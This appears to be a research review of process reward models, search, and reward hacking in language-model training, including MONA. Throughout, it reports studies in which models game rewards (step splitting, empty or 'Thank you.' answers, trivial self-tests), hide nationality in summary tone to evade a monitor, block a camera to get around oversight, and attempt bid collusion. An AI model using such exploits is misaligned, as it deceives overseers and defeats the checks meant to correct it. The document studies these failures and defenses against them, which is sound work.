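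For mathematics, Puri and colleagues use *particle filtering*, which develops a fixed number of partial solutions, or particles, in parallel. After each step, a PRM scores every particle, and the system draws the same number with replacement, each with probability proportional to e^score. High-scoring particles tend to be copied several times, but low-scoring ones can still survive. With scores between 0 and 1, the best particle is at most about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as the worst.

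They compared it with best-of-n and with several beam searches run in parallel, at a budget of 64 solutions. These are the accuracies on MATH-500:

| Language model | One solution | Best-of-64 | Parallel beam searches | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8% | 46.6% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 58.6% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
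| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6% | 83.0% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

Particle filtering performed best throughout, but with the two mathematics models it led parallel beam search by only about two points, or 8 to 10 problems out of 500. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, because parallel beam search also splits its budget among separate searches. Puri and colleagues did not test ordinary beam search.

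Particle filtering can lose good solutions through random copying alone. If 64 particles always score the same, only about 11 of their original first steps still have descendants after ten rounds. Differences in score speed up the loss. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) identifies this loss as a cause of early commitment to poor paths and adds a step to preserve variety. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) proposes rewriting particles after the copying and accepting each change with a probability that keeps the target distribution the same.

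Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that particle filtering can also control accumulating errors without deletions. The number of particles that guarantees a given accuracy grows with H², but the particles advance in parallel, so filtering takes H rounds instead of VGB's roughly H² sequential moves. If the scorer can be wrong by a constant factor, any method that chooses particles without looking ahead needs more of them as responses get longer.

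They then ran particle filtering and best-of-32 100 times on each MATH-500 problem. Particle filtering was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems, so its average gain did not come with large losses on other problems. But the system returned the final particle with the highest PRM score, so this was not pure sampling.

A further test on ten of the problems went against the theory. Golowich and colleagues varied how sharply the PRM separated high-scoring from low-scoring partial solutions, and this time returned a random particle at the end. Settings that moved the particles further from the correct distribution often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores removed more wrong solutions but also lost some kinds of right ones, which matters little when one correct answer is enough.

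## When the model learns to change the steps themselves

Search and sampling don't change the language model, so a process reward model (PRM) can only select among steps that the model already tends to write. Reinforcement learning changes the model by having it write several responses to each prompt, then making those that scored above the group's average more likely. If a different way of dividing an answer into steps scores higher, the model can learn to use it every time.

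Suppose a model puts its whole solution into a single step once in 500 responses. Best-of-16 has such a response among its candidates for only 3% of prompts. A training run that samples 512 responses per update gets about one each time, and if that response scores well, the update makes single-step solutions slightly more common. These increases can accumulate until every response puts the whole solution into one step.

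### Appending, splitting and merging

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) describe three such exploits, which appeared when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. Their main reward model writes a check of each step, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. They first taught the language model to mark its steps with tags.

In the simplest version, the reward was the final verdict, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The language model learned to attempt the problem and then append an easier one that it could solve. In one example, where the right answer was 204 minutes, the model answered 2.5, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½ and earned the full reward. The average reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. A reward model that judged the whole response without checking its steps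 worked until about training step 400 and then failed too, so this exploit doesn't depend on step scores.

Format rules stopped it by giving no reward to a response unless it had exactly one answer section, one boxed result and no text after the answer. With these rules, training on the verdict averaged 47.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known correct answers.

Splitting appeared when 40% of the reward came from the share of steps marked correct and 60% from the verdict. A wrong solution with 8 correct steps out of 10 then earns 0.32. If the model splits the 8 correct steps into 28 trivial ones, the share rises to 28 out of 30 and the reward to 0.37. The training method compares 16 solutions to the same problem and divides the differences in reward by their spread. When all 16 get the same verdict, their rewards differ only because of the share of correct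 steps, so even a small gain can produce a strong training signal.

In one example, the model solved a problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, with the same correct answer. The longer solution wrongly lists 14 among the numbers greater than 16. If the reward model marks that step as wrong, the reward falls by 0.010, about half as much as it would for one wrong step in a 19-step solution. The reward formula behind these figures gave the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues tried.

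Merging appeared under a formula that gives each correct step a reward of 1/K, where K is the number of steps in the solution. Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step earns the full 1. But nine correct steps worth 1/9 each also add up to 1, so the division alone would not favor merging. The bias comes from subtracting the average reward of all steps in the group. If a group has one correct solution with a single step and another with nine, the average reward across the ten steps is 0.2. The single step then gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while the nine steps get a total of 1 − 9 × 0.2 = −0.8. Training therefore discourages the nine-step solution even though every step in it is correct.

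### What each formula rewards

The formula that combines step scores into one reward determines which changes pay. In this invented example, a four-step solution goes wrong at the third step:

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| First step split into seven | seven at 0.9, then 0.8, 0.3, 0.4 | 7.8 | 0.78 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
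| Confident closing line added | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.66 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Everything merged into one step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First step only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Splitting steps raises the average step score, and it raises the sum even more. A confident ending raises the last-step score. Neither change affects the minimum, but merging steps raises it if the PRM scores the combined step higher than it scored the faulty one. Stopping after a good first step raises every measure except the sum.

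*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) gives the general rule for padding. Adding m steps to a solution of k steps changes the average score by m/(k + m) × (the new steps' average − the original average). Six extra steps at 0.9 therefore raise a four-step solution's average of 0.6 by 6/10 × 0.3, or 0.18, as in the table. Extra steps can never raise the minimum step score.

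Real PRMs differ in how they score padding. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) took 4,687 solutions and added steps that restated or rechecked earlier ones. The score rose by more than 10% in 48% of cases with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 39% with DeepSeek's PRM, 22% with Math-Shepherd and 2% with RLHFlow's. Math-Shepherd's average score fell slightly, so indiscriminate padding would not help there, but a model in training could learn which kinds of padding raise the score.

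Shihab and Afrin tested the minimum step score with edits that made a correct solution wrong and usually added text that seemed to verify it. On school mathematics problems, 44 edits raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's average step score and only one raised the minimum. On the harder MATH-500 problems, 41 edits raised the average and 19 raised the minimum, but the minimum never rose by more than 0.02, while the average rose by up to 0.23. The minimum can rise when an edit rewrites the lowest-scoring step instead of adding to it.

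### Summed and minimum rewards in training

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared the sum and the minimum as training rewards. Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. In one solution from their training run, three planning steps scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, but four of the six solving steps were wrong and scored below zero. The planning steps therefore get credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solving steps get negative credit, including the two that scored 0.90 and 0.70. Training on these credits makes planning more common and solving less common, and the model learned to plan without ever solving the problem.

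Cheng and colleagues instead give every step up to the worst one credit equal to the lowest score, and give later steps none. In practice they use a smooth version that puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. In the same example, every step gets negative credit, and the first wrong step gets the most.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the sum of step scores collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Training on the minimum step score raised the average to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from checking final answers, and matched the MATH-500 accuracy of final-answer checking in about 30% of the training steps. *PRPO* (2026) argues that Cheng and colleagues' method keeps only the lowest step score and so loses much of the information in the rest, especially the higher ones.

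The minimum also failed eventually. At about training step 270, accuracy fell sharply while rewards kept rising, and the model began to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that a PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect that nothing follows. "Thank you." contains no mathematical mistake, and there are no later steps to lower the minimum.

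Subtracting the average step reward of the other responses from each step's reward also led to a version of the merging exploit. Solutions with more steps lost more reward, so the model learned to write one enormous step. Subtracting a baseline per token, scaled by the maximum response length, removed that bias.

### One opening step, or none

The PRM's training labels affect which short answer the model learns to give. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained two PRMs from the same base model on the same solutions. One learned from human labels of the first wrong step. The other had no such labels and learned from a language model's own probabilities that each step was right or wrong. They then used each PRM to train three language models with Cheng and colleagues' minimum formula, for up to 532 updates:

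| Language model | PRM with human labels | PRM without human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | collapsed within 50 updates | no collapse |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | collapsed after several hundred updates | no collapse |
| Qwen2.5-7B | empty answers from about update 30 | one opening step from about update 100 |

The PRM trained on human labels gave a reward of about 0.65 to responses that contained only line breaks. The other PRM led Qwen2.5-7B to write one correct sentence and stop. For example, when asked to solve an equation with an absolute value, the model stated the two cases, solved neither, and received a reward of 0.99. Since the reward was the lowest score of any step, adding another step could not have raised it and might have lowered it.

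To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM by the ordinary supervised method, but on labels that the unsupervised PRM had produced. With this PRM, the language model no longer gave empty answers and instead put a complete solution into one long step. A reader may still find that solution useful, but the PRM has no separate steps to check. The labels therefore seem to matter more than the training method, although this test covered only one language model.

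Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, using only PRM scores as the reward. With Skywork's PRM, the reward was the score of the last step. It rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, about one problem in 30. With Qwen's PRM, the reward was the lowest step score. It reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to 0% because the model answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

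The responses that Skywork's PRM favored were long and elaborate but wrong. To see how much of the reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the responses reworded without changing the mathematics. On new problems, training raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, but rewording lowered it to 0.472, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain. Accuracy hardly improved, so the other 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning. They also found that text optimized to raise the score can make some PRMs overrate flawed solutions.

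These problems were far too hard for such a small model, so it had little chance to raise its reward without an exploit. Cheng and colleagues used easier problems, and their models improved considerably before the exploit took over. The two runs with Skywork's and Qwen's PRMs also used different formulas, so we can't tell from them whether the PRM or the formula caused the different exploits.

### Penalties on steps and length

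Penalizing each step can remove the incentive to split steps, but it can also strengthen the incentive to stop early. In the table of invented scores, a penalty of 0.04 per step lowers the average-based reward to 0.44 for the original solution and 0.38 for the split one. The first step alone receives 0.86, and its lead over the original solution grows from 0.30 to 0.42.

Something similar may have happened in *ExpRL* (2026), where the language model normally separated its steps with a standard marker. After training with step rewards and a length penalty, many of its responses had only one step or none. A related model trained without the penalty kept a wide range of step counts. *ExpRL* attributes the loss of steps mainly to the penalty, but the two runs also used different language models.

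*SCOPE-RL* (2026) multiplies a score for useful steps by factors for brevity and for the absence of redundant or faulty steps. Because these are multiplied, an answer with no useful steps should earn nothing, however short it is. The reward still depends on a scorer to identify useful steps, and a model could learn to exploit the scorer's errors.

Rahman and colleagues recommend step penalties against both splitting and merging but don't define the penalties. Without them, the number of steps also grew under another of their formulas, which reinforces only correct steps in successful solutions and discourages only wrong steps in failed ones. The PRM performed poorly on the long solutions and marked few steps wrong, so the formula had few steps to discourage. This formula, presumably with penalties in place, still gave the best accuracy of the four, at 44.0% on three benchmarks compared with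 41.1% for the verdict alone.

Another approach is to correct the PRM. Shihab and Afrin trained Qwen's PRM to give lower scores to the padded wrong solutions they had found, then attacked it again on 54 other problems. The attack succeeded on between 2 and 4 problems, down from 8, and the largest rise in score fell from 0.33 to about 0.2. They did not train a language model against the corrected PRM, which would be a harder test.

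### Checking the final answer

Cheng and colleagues also combined the minimum with a check of the final answer on 10% of the problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this prevented the collapse and raised average accuracy to 53.3%, from 49.3% with the PRM alone. Most of that increase comes from AMC 2023, a set of only 40 problems, on which the combination solved nine more. On the other four benchmarks, the averages were 46.0% and 45.4%. The combination also helped the other two language models, by 2 and 3 points.

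The same remedy was less reliable for Gadetsky and colleagues. With the human-labeled PRM, all three language models still collapsed when 10% of the problems had answer checks, and the smallest collapsed sooner than without them. This may be because a check worth 1 point on a tenth of the problems adds at most 0.1 to the average reward of an honest answer. If the PRM gives an empty answer 0.65 and an honest attempt 0.4, the empty answer still earns more on average.

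Even when every final answer is checked, splitting steps can still raise the reward if the formula adds the step and answer rewards together. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier method that takes a weighted average of the mean step score and the correctness of the answer. With equal weights, a wrong solution whose steps average 0.60 gets a reward of 0.30, and splitting its first step as in the table raises this to 0.39.

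A stricter rule counts step rewards only when the final result is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) discusses this rule for web agents, which had learned to collect step rewards by repeatedly filling in form fields and never submitting the form. The rule removes that incentive, but it also removes all guidance from step rewards at the start of training, when every attempt fails. The proposed compromise always rewards valid structure and safety, rewards progress that a program can verify, and gives efficiency bonuses only when the attempt succeeds.

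If the reward depends only on the whole response, dividing the same text differently doesn't alone change the reward. An answer check also gives zero to "Happy Birthday." and to a solution that stops after its first sentence. A last-step PRM score is also a single number at the end of the response, but it doesn't provide the same protection because a PRM can give a good first step a high score as part of an unfinished solution that is going well.

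Exploits that don't depend on step boundaries remain possible when the reward covers the whole response. Rahman and colleagues' whole-response reward model overrated responses with the appended problems until the researchers added format rules. If the reward is a learned score, the model can also still exploit wording and length that the score overrates.

Even a check against the known answer can reward bad text. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, which combined answer checks with doubled step rewards, long and highly repetitive responses began to pass the check at step 361, and training collapsed four steps later. Giving zero reward to responses flagged by a repetition detector helped little, because the model learned kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

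When the correct answer is unknown, some methods reward agreement between responses. Rahman and colleagues rewarded each response that matched the most common of 16 answers. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as it did when answers were checked for correctness, but after 150 training steps it collapsed because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

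## Flaws that step-by-step optimization misses

Looking only a short way ahead can protect against a flawed objective, even though in many of the cases so far, selecting or rewarding small pieces gave more chances to exploit a scoring error. In an early example from machine translation, the flawed score was the language model's own probability for a sentence, not the output of a reward model.

### The empty translation

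Translation systems of the late 2010s assigned a probability to every possible translation and searched for the most probable one. Checking every translation was impossible, so most systems used beam search, which extends candidate translations one token at a time and scores them by probability. Beam search often misses the most probable translation, so a more thorough search might be expected to translate better.

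Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested this with an exact search. Every added token lowers a translation's probability, so their search could safely drop a partial translation once it became less probable than the best complete one found so far. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

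| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Returned an empty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token each time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half the sentences, the model gave its highest probability to a translation with no words. A larger and better model did so for 25.8% of sentences, and two other types of network did so for 41.2% and 47.7%. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the empty translation was almost always the most probable.

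This happens because a translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens, each with probability 0.6. Its total probability is about 1 in 27,000. If the model gives the end marker a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the first position, the empty translation is 2.7 times as probable as the good one. If the good translation had 40 such tokens, an end-marker probability of 1 in 700 million would be enough to make the empty translation more probable.

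Beam search rarely finds the empty translation because it compares candidates before the good translation has accumulated most of its negative log-probability. For the empty translation to enter the beam, the end marker must rank among the top 10 of about 32,000 possible first tokens. The empty translation must then compete with partial translations that are still short. After five tokens, the good translation in the example is nearly 800 times as probable as the empty one, and it stays ahead until the 19th token. By then, other partial translations have probably pushed the empty one out of the beam.

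A wider beam weakens this protection. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that an English-German model's BLEU score peaked at a beam width of 10 and then fell as translations became too short.

Stahlberg and Byrne also ran exact search on translations of a fixed length. On the 48% of sentences for which this was feasible, the most probable translation of the same length as beam search's output scored 37.0, the same as beam search. The model's probabilities were therefore a reasonable guide to quality among translations of equal length. The flaw appeared when comparing translations of different lengths, and beam search compares unfinished translations only with others of the same length. Dividing each log-probability by the translation's length raised exact search's score from 27.2 to 36.4, still slightly below ordinary beam search.

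### What beam search favors instead

Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, explain beam search's success by describing it as an exact search for a different objective. They use *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, so an improbable token has a high surprisal. For a beam of width 1, the objective is

log-probability of the translation − λ × total penalty,

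where the penalty at each position is the squared difference between the surprisal of the chosen token and the lowest surprisal available there. As λ grows without limit, the best translation under this objective becomes the one that beam search finds. A similar formula covers wider beams.

In the 20-token example, the good translation uses the most probable token at every position, so it has no penalty. The empty translation uses a token with a surprisal of 9.2 where the most probable token has a surprisal of 0.5, so its penalty is about 76. Its advantage in log-probability is only 1.0, so the good translation scores better for any λ above 0.013.

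Meister and colleagues connect this to the *uniform information density* hypothesis from cognitive science, which holds that people prefer sentences that spread information evenly. For example, many people find "the family that you cook for" easier than "the family you cook for", because "that" marks the start of the clause before its content begins. An immediate end marker is the extreme opposite because it puts all the surprisal into one token.

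The mathematical result explains little by itself, because infinitely penalizing every departure from the most probable token nearly restates the search rule. The experiments are better evidence. With a moderate penalty, even exact search came close to ordinary beam search's BLEU score. On 1,000 English-French sentences, widening an ordinary beam from 5 to 500 lowered BLEU from 36.4 to 14.7, while the best penalized version still scored 36.4 at a width of 500.

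It is less clear whether evenness causes the benefit. The two penalties that measured evenness most directly did worse than penalties that also discouraged high surprisal, so avoiding very improbable tokens may explain most of the benefit. *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (2023) also presents the link to evenness as a hypothesis.

### Training each step on immediate approval

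Beam search's protection was accidental, but a training method can limit foresight on purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* in *MONA*. It targets multi-step exploits, where an early action sets up a high reward later. A step here is usually a whole turn by the language model, such as writing a program, rather than a line of reasoning.

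Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with both its immediate reward and the rewards that follow. It therefore reinforces early actions that make later rewards easier to get, whether or not anyone understands why they help. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which is based on how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The overseer may think far ahead but must not observe what the action leads to. In practice, the software splits each recorded attempt into single steps before the usual training update.

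Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The reward for the tests has a weight of 0.1, as in one of the paper's experiments, but the scores here are invented:

| Tests | Weighted test reward | Program reward | Credit to the tests, ordinary training | Credit to the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Trivial | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

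Ordinary training reinforces the trivial tests because the program then passes them easily. MONA slightly favors the thorough ones. Both methods use the same rewards, so preventing the exploit requires keeping the later reward from reinforcing the earlier step, in addition to scoring each step separately.

### Easy tests, hidden nationality and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, using the same rewards for both in each of the two language-model tasks.

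In the programming environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a problem, then a solution. A second copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to consider whether they covered the problem. The solution's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model had learned to repeat one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its solution returned the input unchanged. Later, it wrote solutions that always returned the same value. On average over ten runs of each method, the model trained with MONA earned less of the training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

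Farquhar and colleagues told Gemini to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at these problems to improve much. The results therefore show more about how the exploit arises than about how a real coding assistant would behave.

In the second environment, the model summarized an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality in the summary. The data were biased so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model received 1 point for matching the rewarded decision and −1 for a mismatch, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

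With ordinary training, the reward exceeded 0.4 and the model almost never triggered the monitor. The model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the finances favorably. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it stressed how little money was left. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's reward fell sharply. With MONA, the reward stayed near 0.4 and the same change had no effect.

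The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one experiment, a sign error rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet the model still encoded nationality in the tone instead. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

In the third environment, Camera Dropbox, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid, earning 1 point per box and losing 0.01 per move. The designers want only one box delivered, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can exploit this setup by blocking the camera with one box and then delivering both boxes. Approval came from the value function of an agent that behaved as intended, so it gave no credit for the extra points that blocking the camera made possible.

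*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original experiment's published data. With ordinary training, the agent used the exploit in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0% and 99.9%. MONA also worked on an agent that began by always blocking the camera, so it does more than keep the agent from discovering the exploit.

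Multi-step exploits don't always emerge. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game in which two agents could earn more by agreeing who would win each auction. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several ways of colluding, including hiding information in the size of their bids, but went back to competing. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the training setup. The result provides little evidence about MONA because there was no lasting exploit to prevent.

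### Lost capability

The main drawback of MONA is that it also discourages good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate. For example, Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made it difficult or impossible for the Go program AlphaGo to learn Move 37, which it played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts at first but later proved brilliant.

They reply that judging a plan is easier than inventing one, so a model can still surpass its overseer. They prove that if approval equals an expert's exact value function, an ideally trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. This guarantees only that the agent does no worse than the expert on the specified reward, which may itself be flawed.

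In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) questioned whether Move 37 was a good example, because experts took it seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgments and measuring how far it surpassed that player. Lindner, one of MONA's developers, welcomed the idea. This experiment would measure the loss of capability directly, which the original experiments can't do because they used tasks where the ordinary reward was known to be misleading. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, for which they thought better monitoring would usually be enough.

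### Dependence on the overseer

MONA's protection can disappear if approval depends on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the outcome of the copy's decision as approval. The model being trained soon learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy made the rewarded decision. The exploit returned even though each step was still trained separately.

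Approval based on predictions can fail in a similar way. In the interview, Filan described an overseer who foresees a good-looking result but not the bad means of reaching it. For example, the overseer might approve a business plan because it will be profitable, without foreseeing that the profit will come from fraud. An overseer who foresaw neither would have no reason to approve the plan, and one who foresaw both would object. Lindner agreed that partial foresight is dangerous and that a prediction market could produce it, since some traders might foresee the reward without reporting how it would be achieved. He thought it less likely with a person who imagines each stage of the plan.

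Random mistakes by the overseer did less harm than Lindner had expected. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers added noise to the approval and let the agent optimize over more than one move. Longer horizons compensated for the noisy approval, and horizons of roughly 5 to 15 moves still produced the intended behavior. But Lindner considers random noise a mild test, and a consistent bias toward actions that set up an exploit could do more harm.

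Heath replaced the ideal approval with classifiers trained on examples. The best one led to no exploits, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. These were mostly single runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to exploit anything. The result therefore doesn't show that a learned overseer is safe, and longer training could either improve performance or produce the exploit.

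### Exploits within one step

MONA does not prevent exploits that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a solution that listed each test input with its expected answer. The length penalty kept this from increasing the model's reward. Flattery in a single reply is another single-step exploit, as is anything else that takes advantage of a flaw in how an overseer judges one response.

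The loan task could also have a single-step exploit. Filan pointed out that summaries might happen to differ slightly by nationality. MONA would still reward the second step for learning to use those differences. Lindner agreed that stronger training might produce this, particularly because the model needs only one bit of information.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step exploits are easier to detect, because the model has fewer ways to mislead the overseer or reach unfamiliar situations. They advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. The length penalty is a weaker defense because it works only if the designers foresee or notice the exploit, and MONA is meant to work without that.

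### When the early pieces earn nothing

The translation and MONA results suggest that step-by-step optimization misses a flaw when the first steps toward exploiting it score no better than the alternatives at that point, counting any forecast of later reward as part of the score.

The empty translation is one such flaw. It consists only of the end marker, which scores far below the alternatives at the first position. It outscores other translations only after they have lost probability over many tokens. Token-by-token search avoids it because its scores leave out those later losses, not because it chooses one token at a time. If a scorer gave each partial translation the log-probability of its best completion, the end marker in the 20-token example would score −9.2 and the best first word −10.2. Token-by-token search would then return the empty translation immediately.

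In Camera Dropbox, blocking the camera takes extra moves and earns no approval, so a one-step agent doesn't learn to do it. An agent does learn it once its horizon is long enough to include the extra points. When Farquhar and colleagues changed the task so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent could safely optimize over longer horizons. Very noisy approval led to more exploits than no approval, presumably because it sometimes rewarded the first moves of the exploit by chance. The return of the loan exploit also fits this explanation, because the frozen copy's decisions gave slanted summaries their own score.

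The programming task is a less clear example. Trivial tests can be correct, so Filan asked why MONA didn't learn to write them. If trivial and thorough tests earned the same score, training would favor neither, and the model's initial habits would determine which kind it wrote. Lindner thinks the rating model also gave some credit for thoroughness, although it was asked only about validity and correctness. The researchers didn't test a rating based on correctness alone. If the rating model had scored trivial tests slightly higher, perhaps because they are easier to check, MONA would have reinforced them too.

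An exploit can also begin with an action that scores well for an unrelated reason. Farquhar and colleagues show that short-sighted optimization can be erratic, using two paths whose rewards are +1, −10, +100 and −1, +10, −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the second and loses 91. If the +100 were a scoring error, only the more short-sighted agent would exploit it.

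The condition doesn't protect against flaws where every piece raises the score, such as an answer full of made-up statistics, or against splitting a solution into extra steps when each one adds reward. How often the condition holds in practice depends on whether an exploit's first moves look useful to the overseer. Lindner expects them to look strange or pointless to people. The experiments can't settle this, because Farquhar and colleagues designed the environments to contain a known kind of multi-step exploit.
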